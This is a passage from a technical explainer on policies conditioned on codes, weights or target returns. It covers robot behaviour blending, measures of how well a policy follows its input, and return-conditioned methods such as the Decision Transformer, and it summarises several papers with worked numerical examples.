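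softmin(x₁, …, xₖ) = −γ log Σᵢ exp(−xᵢ/γ).

This approaches the ordinary minimum as γ goes to 0. Zhang and colleagues choose it because it has a derivative everywhere, which lets training adjust the encoder through it. A derivative seems unnecessary here, since the distances between recorded traces are fixed and don't depend on the encoder.

The choice of trace matters more. Dynamic time warping ignores speed, which suits a robot that can reach a handle by several routes but would suit the racing car less well. If a careful driver and a reckless one followed the same line at different speeds, a comparison of their positions would not distinguish them, so the designer would have to include speed in the trace.

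The next step is to train an encoder that gives each demonstration a code. As in Wang's earlier method, the encoder belongs to a variational autoencoder. PDP adds a geometry loss,

L_geo = E[(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − κ · dᵢⱼ)²],

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between traces i and j, and κ is a constant that sets the scale. With κ = 0.1, two traces that are 10 apart should have codes that are 1 apart. If their codes are 1.5 apart, the penalty is 0.25. Over many pairs, this loss arranges the codes like towns on a map, with similar behaviours close together.

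The diffusion policy then learns to produce the recorded actions from the robot's observations and the code. The code modulates features at several layers of the network, as in FiLM. Training alternates between the encoder and the policy. The policy's errors never update the encoder, because that could distort the map.

A code also makes the policy's task easier. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer left with an average action of −1, half steer right with an average of 1, and the variance within each group is 0.01. The overall variance is 1.01, nearly all of it due to the choice of side, and a code that identifies the side leaves only 0.01. In Zhang's experiments, modulating the features with the code reduced the training loss nearly tenfold compared with using no code. Appending the code to the policy's input barely reduced the loss, which suggests that the network made little use of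 the code.

### Fitting a code to a new demonstration

Zhang's team tested PDP mainly by blocking behaviours it had learned. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to reach round an obstacle to push a drawer shut. The demonstrations include ten recordings of each of eight routes, which combine four directions with a narrow or wide detour. In another task, the arm picks up a cup by one of four permitted points on its rim.

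In two test scenes per task, new obstacles or missing grasp points left only one of the trained behaviours possible. In a third scene, none of them worked. Each method received one successful demonstration of what to do in the new scene. PDP adapts to it without changing the network's weights:

1. The encoder converts the new demonstration into a starting code.
2. The program measures how well the policy, given this code, predicts the noise added to the demonstrated actions.
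3. It adjusts the code by gradient descent to reduce the error, with a small penalty on long codes to keep the result near the training data.
4. The robot acts with the final code.

The table gives average success rates, in percent, over eight simulated tasks.

| Method | Use of the new demonstration | One trained behaviour still works | No trained behaviour works |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | Adjusts the code | 96.0 | 93.0 |
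| VQ-BeT | Follows waypoints taken from it | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| Diffusion-ES | Searches for similar movements | 52.9 | 21.9 |
| Behavioural cloning | Trains the network further | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| Standard diffusion policy | Adjusts the noise | 23.0 | 13.4 |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the scene where no trained behaviour works, VQ-BeT always closed the drawer and opened a microwave in 96.7% of trials, according to Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that every baseline fails there. VQ-BeT failed completely on several other tasks, and no method matched PDP across all eight. When a real robot arm had to open a drawer, PDP succeeded in all five attempts in every scene. The standard diffusion policy succeeded in all five attempts in the original scene, but in only three, one and two in the three changed scenes.

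The team then removed parts of the method and repeated the test on two tasks in the scene where no trained behaviour works. Success rates are again in percent.

| Version | Closing the drawer | Picking up the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Full PDP | 100 | 82.5 |
| Codes trained without the geometry loss | 11.7 | 62.5 |
| One category per trained behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| Code appended to the policy's input | 82.5 | 25.0 |
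| No code | 40.0 | 15.8 |

Categories fail because they have no intermediate values to search. The geometry loss makes the largest difference in the drawer task, but the 11.7% figure averages three training runs with a standard deviation of 20.2, which is what two complete failures and one run at 35% would give. In the cup task, how the code enters the network matters more, with 82.5% for modulation and 25% for appending. This gap is much larger than the one Bauersfeld's team found with their drone, perhaps because the grasps differ in kind, while the drone's laps differed mainly in speed.

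The method's success depends mostly on the encoder. In the drawer task, the first code it produced succeeded in 98.3% of trials without adjustment. In the cup task, ten rounds of adjustment raised success from 61.7% to 81.7%. When the starting code was random, success after 100 rounds was only 2.5% in the drawer task and 53.3% in the cup task. The method therefore needs a successful demonstration of the new behaviour, and Zhang's team expect it to work only when that behaviour lies within or near the range of the training data.

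These tests show that a code unlike any used in training can produce useful new behaviour, but not that a code halfway between two others produces behaviour halfway between theirs. The evidence for that is qualitative. The team moved the code along straight and curved paths between groups of demonstrations and plotted the results. In the drawer task, the gripper's route changed smoothly and avoided the obstacle. In the cup task, the grasp moved gradually round the rim.

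The cup also shows that a smooth change between two valid behaviours can pass through ones that fail. Only four points on the rim count as valid grasps, so in the original scene a grasp halfway between two of them fails. The standard diffusion policy, which has no code, often grasped the cup at such invalid points and succeeded in only 15.8% of trials in that scene, compared with 90% for PDP.

This problem remains even if the map of behaviours is accurate. If codes reflect the distances between routes, the midpoint between a route on the left of an obstacle and a similar one on the right would correspond to a route through the obstacle. A robot arm can also pass above or below the obstacle, so a curved path through the codes could connect left to right using only routes that work, but a car can only pass on the left or right. The geometry loss also applies only to the codes of demonstrations,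 and no part of the training specifies what the policy should do between them.

### Training the points in between

Stölzle, Rusch and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Move in Rhythm*, do train the intermediate settings. Their policies produce repeated movements, such as wiping a surface or swimming. An invertible network translates the robot's position into a simpler space in which the movement is a circle of radius R. There, the distance r from the centre changes at the rate

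α(1 − r²/R²)r,

where α is a positive constant. The rate is positive inside the circle and negative outside it, so the robot returns to the circle after a disturbance while it continues to move round. The team prove that, for any fixed setting of the conditioning input, the real movement also settles into a repeating cycle from almost any starting position.

This guarantee covers settings that were absent from training. It ensures that an intermediate setting produces a stable rhythm, but it doesn't determine the shape of the movement. For that, the team add a smoothness loss:

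1. Draw a random setting z between two trained settings, and a random point on the circle.
2. Translate the point back into robot positions three times, using z and each of the two trained settings.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the position for z and the weighted average of the other two.

Suppose that at some point in the stroke a turtle robot's flipper is at 10° when swimming backwards (z = −1) and at 30° when swimming forwards (z = 1). The loss then sets a target of 15° at z = −0.5 and 20° at z = 0. "Halfway" between the two behaviours therefore means the average of their flipper positions at the same point in the stroke.

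The turtle robot's policy was trained on only the two demonstrated strokes, but its movement changed smoothly between them, including at the untrained settings of −0.5 and 0.5. Stölzle's team also found that transitions were smoother in policies trained with the smoothness loss than in those trained without it. They illustrate these results with plots and video of the movements. A flipper stroke halfway between two others does not necessarily move the turtle at a speed halfway between theirs. For example, a blend of forward and backward swimming might leave it roughly in place.

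As with the obstacle, averaging positions causes problems when one demonstrated cycle passes an object on the left and another passes it on the right, because the smoothness loss pulls the intermediate cycle towards the object. Differences in timing can also cause problems, since two identical strokes half a cycle out of step average to almost no movement. An optional loss ties each point in a demonstration to a phase of the cycle, which gives the designer some control over how the two strokes line up.

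### Keeping codes on a sphere

A midpoint can also fail because its code is unlike any the policy has received. Many methods train their codes to resemble random draws from a many-dimensional bell curve. In 100 dimensions, nearly all such codes have a length close to 10, and the standard deviation is about 0.7. The midpoint between two unrelated codes has a length of only about 7, roughly four standard deviations below the average.

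One remedy is to keep all the codes on a sphere. Xu, Schulter and colleagues (2026), in *InterPrior*, do this for a simulated humanoid that handles objects, to prevent codes unlike those in training from causing unnatural movements. Blending then follows an arc along the surface instead of a straight line through the interior. For codes z₀ and z₁ separated by an angle θ, spherical interpolation gives

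z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · z₀ + sin(tθ) · z₁] / sin θ.

The length stays constant as t goes from 0 to 1.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, used this formula on a real humanoid robot. Their policy learned in simulation without a fixed task, while a discriminator rewarded it for resembling recorded human movement. Each code stands for a reward, and the policy learns to act in the way that earns the most of it. To obtain the code for a new reward r, the program averages over many states:

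z = E[B(s) · r(s)],

where B is a learned function that describes each state by a vector. The team set t to 0.5 for pairs of existing skills and ran the results in simulation and on the robot. They report meaningful intermediate skills without further training, but they show them in pictures and give no success rates.

Their formula suggests that such a midpoint corresponds to the behaviour that maximises an equally weighted sum of the two rewards. This is because the code for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their codes, and at t = 0.5 the arc passes through the same direction as the ordinary average. Multiplying a code by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, so only the direction matters. In principle, the midpoint can therefore act as a switch between the two behaviours, rather than a blend of them, when the available compromises are poor.

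The humanoid's most convincing combinations involve rewards that don't compete. Combining a reward for raising the arms with one for walking backwards made the robot do both. The arms and legs can largely work separately, so a policy that satisfies both requests loses little on either, like the compromise worth (7, 7). Li's team also found that one reward for raising the arms could lead to several different behaviours, depending on which random sample of states the program used to compute the code. A request that leaves much of the body free doesn't determine a single behaviour, so there is no single midpoint between it and another request.

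Hua, Chen and Xu (2022), in *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training*, tested blends that are easier to judge. They trained a simulated two-legged runner at ten target speeds, from 1 to 10 metres per second, and let the network learn a code for each. Training adds random noise to each code and then rescales it to a length of 1, so the policy also learns to act on nearby points of the sphere. To blend two codes, the program computes

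z′ = normalise[βz₁ + (1 − β)z₂].

The team used the codes for 1 and 2 metres per second to produce running at 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7. They searched for the value of β that best fitted each speed, so the test shows that the intermediate speeds lie somewhere on the arc, but not that β = 0.5 gives 1.5 metres per second. Moving the input halfway could still give a speed close to one end.

Their combinations of different kinds of movement were rougher. Blending walking backwards with standing on the front leg produced an upright backward walk with pauses to keep balance. Blending running with jumping made the runner jump while running backwards, though only after some attempts. In ablations, the noise made training more stable, and the sphere improved interpolation and composition.

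Setting β to 1.5 moves the code past one end of the arc, but rescaling keeps its length the same. The policy therefore receives a code from further round the sphere, which may or may not produce a stronger version of the trained behaviour at that end.

### Searching for the result instead of the midpoint

If the user cares about a measurable result, the program can automatically search for a code that produces it. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, did this for a two-legged runner with two rewards, one for moving forwards and one for saving energy. They first collected runs from many policies, each trained on a different weighted sum of the rewards, including some that were only partly trained.

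Their encoder turns a sample of a policy's states and actions into a code h. In the ideal version, this code is an average over everything the policy does:

h_π = E[f(s, a)],

where f describes each state-action pair by a vector. This gives the midpoint a clear but perhaps unwelcome meaning. A policy that tosses a coin before each run spends half its time on each behaviour, so its code is exactly halfway between theirs. A code halfway between careful and reckless driving would therefore describe a driver who alternates between the two. The learned encoder only approximates this average, but the example shows that even a well-defined midpoint need not be a compromise.

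Li, Rozada and Ribeiro train further networks to predict each reward total from the code, rather than relying on midpoints. The user sets a target for one total and a limit on the other. In one example, the program started from a fast but wasteful policy with a forward total of about 8,000 and an energy total of about −4,000. The target was a forward total of 6,000, with an energy total no lower than −3,000. The program changed the code step by step until the predicted totals met both conditions, and the policy then acted with the final code.

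Two features keep the search reliable. During training, a ranking loss places policies with similar totals close together, so small steps tend to change the totals gradually. During the search, the program looks up the training codes nearest to the current one, finds the main directions in which they vary, and moves only in those directions. Without this restriction, the search drifted into regions where the predicted totals no longer matched the runner's real performance.

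The researchers set 100 such tasks, with random starting points, targets and limits.

| How the codes were trained | Search found a solution | Average error from the target | Average breach of the energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% | 11.67% | 0.13% |
| Without the ranking loss | 11% | 40.8% | 44.13% |
| With a different contrastive loss | 55% | 25.47% | 8.93% |
| With the ranking loss but an ordinary autoencoder | 62% | 12.44% | 3.56% |

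In the first column of results, a solution counts whenever the model's own predictions meet the request. The other two columns come from running the policy and show that the predictions are useful but imprecise. An error of 11.67% on a target of 6,000 would be about 700. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the ranking loss, since the ordinary autoencoder comes close to the full method with the same loss.

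Unlike a weighted sum, this search can select a policy in a dent in the frontier, if one of the codes produces such a policy. But it controls only the totals that the user specifies. Many ways of running could have the same forward total and energy use, and the search returns whichever suitable code it reaches, even if the gait is unlike any the user had in mind.

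## Measuring whether the policy follows the input

If a user asks the two-legged runner for a forward total of 6,000, a tester can run the policy and compare the result with the request. Most conditioning inputs can't be checked this directly. For example, a reckless weight of 0.7 doesn't specify a speed or a number of overtaking moves, so the tester first has to decide what behaviour would count as following it.

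Users need at least four things from the input. Changing it should change the behaviour, in the right direction and by as much as they expect, without affecting anything they didn't ask to change. The table gives a measure for each of these, along with the score of a policy that ignores the input.

| What the user needs | Measure | Score if the policy ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| An effect | Change in the requested quantity between the lowest and highest settings | About 0 |
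| The right direction | Rank correlation between setting and behaviour | About 0 |
| The expected size | Error along the requested change, divided by the size of that change | 1 |
| No side effects | Change in the quantities that the user wanted to keep | About 0, which is a perfect score |

A policy that ignores the user's input causes no side effects, so the last measure means little without the others. Such a policy can also perform its task very well, which makes it easy to mistake for one that follows the input.

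### Testing for any effect

The simplest test is to remove the input, as Fang's team did with robots' instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) ran the same test on one of those policies and found that performance fell significantly only on the group with the longest tasks. In *LangForce*, a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with them, so success rates alone would barely distinguish the two.

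A policy that doesn't receive the input also makes a useful baseline. When Petitbois and colleagues tested SCIQL, they included a cloned policy that received no style label. It showed the requested style 50.0% of the time on the humanoid task with two categories, and 33.3% on the one with three. Every time step belongs to exactly one of k categories, so the policy's shares across them add up to 1 and average 1/k, however it behaves. On the task with three categories, cloning with labels scored 47.1%, only about a fifth of the way from this baseline to 100%, and SCIQL scored 83.5%, three quarters of the way.

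### Hypervolume and expected utility

Researchers who train policies on several weighted rewards usually report other measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of reward combinations, down to a fixed reference point, that the agent's results under different weights match or beat. With two rewards, it is an area. Expected utility is the highest weighted sum of rewards among those results, averaged over many possible sets of weights.

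Suppose one driving policy follows the user's weights and scores (9, 2), (6, 6) or (2, 9) on careful and reckless driving. Another ignores the weights and always scores (8, 8).

| | Follows the weights | Ignores the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, measured from (0, 0) | 18 + 24 + 6 = 48 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Expected utility | 7.29 | 8 |

The policy that ignores the user scores higher on both measures. In one sense this is justified, because it gives the user a higher weighted sum unless one weight exceeds 6/7. But neither measure depends on which request led to which result. Reversing the first policy's settings, so that a request for careful driving produced (2, 9), would leave both of its scores unchanged.

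To see whether this matters in practice, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, compared three kinds of agent in three games. Each game had three separate rewards:

- In Tetris, the agent earned rewards for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once.
- In a version of Snake with many players, it earned rewards for eating food and the remains of other snakes, and lost points for collisions.
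- In a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA), where two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, it earned rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and lost points for dying.

Only one of the three agents received the user's weights as an input. It learned with a version of PPO that estimates the future value of each reward separately, then combines the estimates using the weights. The second agent trained the same way, under the same changing weights, but without receiving them. The third was an ordinary PPO agent that maximised the unweighted sum of the rewards. The researchers trained each agent 30 times per game, selected the best runs and tested them with 30 weight vectors spread evenly over the possible mixtures of rewards.

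| Game | Measure | Reads the weights | Same training, can't read them | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Hypervolume | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| | Expected utility | 5.82 | 5.71 | 5.68 |
| Snake | Hypervolume | 1.02 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| | Expected utility | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| MOBA | Hypervolume | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| | Expected utility | 1.69 | 1.65 | 2.31 |

In Snake and the MOBA, ordinary PPO scored highest on both measures because it earned more reward, even though the user's request cannot affect its behaviour. But the agent conditioned on the weights beat its closest counterpart in every comparison, although the difference in the MOBA was small. Hypervolume can therefore show the benefit of conditioning when the training is otherwise identical.

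Two other common measures did no better. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the weight and return vectors, was 0.783 in Snake for both ordinary PPO and the conditioned agent, which reads the weights. Sparsity, which measures how far apart an agent's results lie, distinguished the conditioned agent in all three games, but researchers normally count low sparsity as good, so the only controllable agent ranked last.

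### Rank correlation

De las Heras Molins's team propose measuring each reward separately with Spearman's rank correlation. The tester ranks the settings by the weight on one reward, ranks the results by how much of that reward the agent earned, and compares the two rankings. If no values are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of settings and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of setting i. A value of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, −1 that one reverses the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The agent that reads the weights achieved the following correlations.

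| Game | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing lines, 0.874 | Dropping pieces, 0.733 | Rotating pieces, 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions, 0.959 | Eating food, −0.160 | Eating remains, −0.655 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience, 0.737 | Staying alive, 0.520 | Destroying towers, 0.056 |

With 30 settings, a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 could easily arise by chance, so there is no good evidence that the weights on food and towers had any effect. Increasing the weight on eating remains reduced the reward that the snakes earned from it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design. Eating remains earns only 0.01, while a collision carries a penalty of 1. Because the weights sum to 1, more weight on remains also means less on the other two rewards. Snakes penalised less for collisions may die before they can eat much, though the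 study doesn't test this.

In Snake, one weight works almost perfectly and another works backwards, but the three correlations average 0.05, which would suggest that the input has no effect. This is a good reason to report each reward's correlation separately, as Ahlberg's team did for MultiGAIL. Because the table covers only the best runs, it doesn't show how reliably training produces a controllable agent.

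*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure but averages it over all objectives. Its agents run a simulated city, dividing resources such as water and labour among competing demands. To compute the ordering score, the benchmark raises the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps, calculates Spearman's correlation between the weight and the result, and rescales it to (ρ + 1)/2. A score of 0.5 is therefore easy to misread, because it means no relation.

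On the three largest problems, with 100 demands and five objectives, the network with the highest hypervolume always had the lowest ordering score. In the most extreme case, a network designed for graphs achieved a hypervolume of 33.7 million, compared with 7.9 million for a plain network. But its ordering score was 0.54, equivalent to an average correlation of only 0.08, while the plain network scored 0.82, equivalent to 0.64. The graph network produced better ways to run the city, but the user had little control over which one was used.

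### A perfect ranking can hide a jump

Suppose a tester tries five settings and measures these returns.

| Setting | Return | Rank of setting | Rank of return | Change from previous setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Every difference in rank is 0, so ρ = 1 − 0 = 1, the same as if the returns had risen in equal steps. But a single step accounts for 5.5 of the total increase of 7.5, or 73%, and a user who moves the input halfway gets only a fifth of the change. A policy that only switches between two behaviours, like the one with reward weights and a poor compromise, can also have a high correlation. If its returns are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and tied returns share their average rank, the correlation is 0.87.

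De las Heras Molins's team suggest Spearman's correlation when users expect some proportionality between weights and returns, because it accounts for the size of rank differences. But ranks don't show how large the returns are, so the correlation tests direction, not step size. To test step size, a tester can draw a straight line between the first and last returns and find the largest departure from it. In the example, the line passes through 5.75 at the middle setting, where the actual return is 3.5, a gap of 2.25, or 30% of the whole range. This measure is suitable only if users expect equal steps.

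Real policies show similar unevenness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a simulated humanoid to get up from the ground, with one weight on saving energy and another on withstanding pushes. As the weight on withstanding pushes rose from 0 to 1 in four equal steps, the robot remained standing after strong pushes in 62.2%, 68.0%, 75.7%, 92.0% and 96.6% of trials. The rate rose at every step, but nearly half of the improvement came from the third. Milder pushes displaced the robot by 1.82, 1.73, 1.62, 1.12 and 0.75 metres at the same settings, so only 19% of the total reduction had occurred by the middle setting. Li and colleagues call these trade-offs smooth, which fits their consistent direction but overstates how even the steps are.

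### Separating the wrong size from side effects

When the user requests a specific change, a tester can measure its size and its side effects together. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a way to do this for language models that rewrite texts, but the calculation works for any behaviour described by several numbers. They split the error into two parts:

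- Miscalibration is the error along the direction of the request, divided by the size of the requested change.
- Orthogonality is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the size of the actual movement.

Suppose a car scores 0.2 for speed and 0.5 for smoothness, and the user asks for a speed of 0.6 with the same smoothness. The car's scores change to 0.4 for speed and 0.35 for smoothness. Its speed changes by half the requested amount, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The scores move a total distance of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25, of which 0.15 is at right angles to the requested change, so orthogonality is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

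For policies that take weights as input, *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast each reward changes as the user raises one weight. Self-PRR is the rate of change in that weight's own reward, and Cross-PRR is the average absolute rate of change in the others. Selectivity is the ratio of the two. If the settings are evenly spaced, the intermediate results cancel out of Self-PRR, so it depends only on the difference between the results at the two ends. For the five returns above, Self-PRR is 7.5, the same as for a steady rise between those ends, so it doesn't detect the jump either.

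The team trained a simulated humanoid to walk using five style rewards, for saving energy, swinging the arms, lifting the feet, placing them wide apart and moving smoothly. They compared several ways of combining the rewards. One adds them up at the start, and another estimates each action's advantage separately for each reward, then adds the results.

| Measure | Adds up rewards | Adds up advantages |
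|---|---|---|
| Self-PRR | 0.454 | 0.232 |
| Cross-PRR | 0.285 | 0.108 |
| Selectivity | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Pairs of settings in the right order | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| Task reward | 0.761 | 0.409 |
| Falls | 7.4% | 8.0% |

The first policy responds more strongly and walks better, while the second causes smaller side effects relative to its response. Some weights barely work, which again can't be seen from the averages. In the second policy, the weight on smoothness had a Self-PRR of 0.009 and put only 53% of pairs in the right order, about chance level. In the first policy, the weights on energy and smoothness changed the other rewards more, on average, than their own.

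However, Cross-PRR includes changes the user asked for as well as side effects. The five weights add up to 1, so raising the weight on arm swing from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers each of the others from about 0.24 to 0.01. The user is therefore also asking for less of everything else, and a policy that obeyed perfectly could still have a high Cross-PRR.

### Checking the behaviour against the label

If the input is a category, such as "fast", a program called a labelling function can check whether the behaviour belongs to it. This idea goes back to *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency* (Zhan, Tseng and colleagues, 2020), whose labelling functions were a model for those in SCIQL. The tester requests label y, runs the policy and applies the labelling function λ to the resulting movement τ. Style-consistency is the share of runs for which λ(τ) = y.

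Zhan's team also used this check in training:

1. The labelling functions label all the demonstrations.
2. A network learns to predict these labels from the movements. The policy can't learn directly from the functions, because a small change in a movement usually leaves its label the same and so gives no hint of how to improve.
3. Another network learns to predict how the state changes after each action.
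4. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations with the requested label. It also generates movements with the help of the second network, and pays a penalty when the first network assigns them the wrong label.

The tests used recorded movements of professional basketball players and a simulated two-legged runner. The table gives style-consistency in percent for the method and for a baseline that receives the same labels but trains without the penalty.

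| Test | Possible requests | Baseline | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, one style at a time | 3 | 61–83 | 81–97 |
| Basketball, distance between start and finish | 6 | 70 | 92 |
| Basketball, five styles at once | 1,024 | 21 | 55 |
| Runner, one style at a time | 2 | 59–68 | 77–80 |
| Runner, three styles at once | 8 | 28 | 40 |

The 55% for five simultaneous styles understates how often the policy follows each one, because a run counts only if all five labels are right. If the styles were independent and equally difficult, each would be right about 89% of the time. The runner's 77–80% is less impressive, since a policy that ignored the label would get about 50%. Zhan and colleagues think the runner's complex physics made its movements hard to predict. They also tried rewarding mutual information between labels and movements, much as InfoGAIL does with its codes, but this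 did little better than the baseline.

### When training uses the measure

A policy trained on a measure can learn to score well on it without doing what the user wants. Chang's team show this with a language model trained to adjust the reading difficulty or formality of a text.

| Training reward | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Low orthogonality only | 1.463 | 0.025 |
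| Low miscalibration only | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Low total error | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Rewarding low orthogonality nearly eliminated side effects, but it raised miscalibration to 1.463, worse than the 1 that leaving the text unchanged would have scored. The original model had copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which trivially avoids side effects. Rewarding the model for reducing total error stopped the copying and greatly reduced miscalibration, although orthogonality ended slightly higher than before training.

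Style-consistency carries a similar risk. The labelling function for distance, for example, depends only on where a player starts and finishes, so a policy could satisfy it with an absurd route in between. The imitation loss discourages this, but imitation and style-consistency can conflict. With the penalty, the basketball policy imitated the recordings almost as well as before, but the runner's policy became noticeably worse at it. The comparison with the baseline is also uneven, because only one of the two policies was trained on a version of the test.

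Zhan's team scored the final policies with the original labelling functions, so a policy that had merely learned to exploit errors in the label-predicting network would have scored badly. They also trained policies on labels with random noise added and tested them with the correct ones. Style-consistency fell by a smaller percentage than the share of labels the noise had changed, which suggests that moderate labelling mistakes aren't disastrous. But random noise is a mild test. If a labelling function consistently measures the wrong thing, for example by treating every slow car as careful, the mistake will affect both training and evaluation. To detect it, a tester needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as the distance the car keeps from others or the judgement of people who watch it drive.

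## Settings beyond the trained range

A user who sets the reckless weight to 1.5 is asking for driving that no recording shows, and there is no agreed standard for judging the result. Extrapolation is easier to test when the conditioning input is a target return, the total reward the policy should earn. Every recording with rewards has a return, so no separate labelling is needed, and a tester can compare the requested return with the one the policy earned. Designers also have a reason to go beyond the data, because they often want a policy to outperform its demonstrators.

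### The return as an input

Schmidhuber proposed this use of the return in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). Ordinary reinforcement learning often predicts the return of an action. The upside-down version takes the desired return as an input and outputs an action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working algorithm whose commands have the form "earn this much reward in this many steps". If there were only a few states and returns, the policy could simply count:

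π(a | s, R, h) = N(s, a, R, h) / N(s, R, h).

The denominator is the number of recorded stretches that start in state s, last h steps and earn a total of R. The numerator counts those that began with action a. If four stretches earned 10 in five steps and three of them began with acceleration, a request for 10 in five steps leads to acceleration 75% of the time. If no stretch earned 12, the formula divides zero by zero. A neural network will still output something for 12, but it extrapolates that output from how actions varied with returns in the data.

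Srivastava's team extrapolate in small steps. During training, they calculate the mean M and standard deviation S of the returns from the best episodes so far, then request returns between M and M + S. If those returns are 80, 90 and 100, the requests lie between 90 and about 98. High-return attempts join the training data and raise the next requests, so the policy soon trains on returns that it previously had to extrapolate to. But the program keeps only the best episodes, so the finished agent may not produce low returns when requested.

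The Decision Transformer has no such opportunity to practise, because it learns from a fixed set of recordings. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read each recording as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here Rₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. At run time, the user chooses R₁ and the program subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. If the user asks for 100 and the agent has earned 3, the remaining target is 97. Chen's team report some success with requests above the best recorded return in the Atari game Seaquest.

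According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally set the initial target return above the highest return that is theoretically possible. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) points out that the target should be large but should also appear in the data, and that these two requirements conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training objective does not constrain what the policy does when the target is far above the returns in the data.

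### Past the best recorded return

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared how the Decision Transformer and RvS respond to requests for higher returns than their training data contains. RvS is a simpler method that gives a plain network only the current state and the average reward the agent should earn per remaining step. The return such policies earn tends to follow the requested return until the request nears the best return in the data. Beyond that point, the Decision Transformer's performance levelled off, while RvS's could collapse.

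How well RvS handled requests for excessively high returns depended partly on the data. The team used three datasets for a simulated two-legged walker. RvS handled such requests well on two of them, one from a mediocre policy and the other from a mixture of mediocre and expert policies. The third dataset contained everything an agent had done while training to a mediocre level, so most of its returns were low. On this dataset, the performance of RvS dropped quickly once the requested return was too high.

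The network's design also mattered. Nguyen's team suspected that the Decision Transformer was stable because its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar target. To test this, they merged the target and the state into a single input, so that the network could no longer separate them. The modified version followed targets closely within the range of the training data, but its performance deteriorated quickly beyond it. The original's stability therefore seems to come from ignoring unfamiliar targets. This helps if the user only wants a high score, but it means that the input no longer steers the policy beyond the range of the training data.

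The team's remedy, CWBC, has two parts. Trajectory weighting makes training concentrate on recordings with high returns. The program sorts the recordings into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with a probability proportional to

f_b / (f_b + λ) · exp(−(r* − r_b) / κ).

Here f_b is the share of recordings in the bin, r_b is their average return and r* is the best return in the data. The constant λ is 0.01, and κ is the gap between r* and the 90th percentile. Suppose r* is 100 and κ is 40. A bin with 30% of the recordings and an average return of 20 gets a weight of 0.97 × 0.14 = 0.13. A bin with 1% of the recordings and an average return of 95 gets 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44. Training therefore draws from the small bin more than three times as often. The first factor keeps a bin with only one or two recordings from dominating.

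The other part, a conservative regulariser, tells the policy what to do when a request is too high:

1. Take a recording whose return is among the top 5%.
2. Add a random amount to its target, so that the new target is at least as high as the best return in the data.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the policy's action for this target and the recorded action.

If a recording earned 95 and the best one earned 100, the program might raise the target to 103. The policy then learns to respond to a request for 103 with the actions that earned 95.

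The table shows results when the team requested an expert's return. A score of 100 corresponds to the expert.

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mediocre policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Cheetah, learning agent | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, learning agent | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper, learning agent | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
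| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

More than 60% of the average gain for RvS comes from the two cheetah datasets in the table, where the unmodified policy had almost completely failed. On the walker, weighting alone improved the policy's response to requests for high returns, but performance still declined when the requested return exceeded the best recorded one. Stopping that decline required the regulariser, which trains the policy to respond to an unachievable request as it would to a high but achievable one. The regulariser prevents a collapse in performance but does not guarantee better results than the best recordings.

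A designer could cap every requested return at the best recorded return. This rules out extrapolation, and the cap itself isn't always the best setting. On one walker dataset, RvS performed best with a target of 80% of the best recorded return.

### Checking actions against the request

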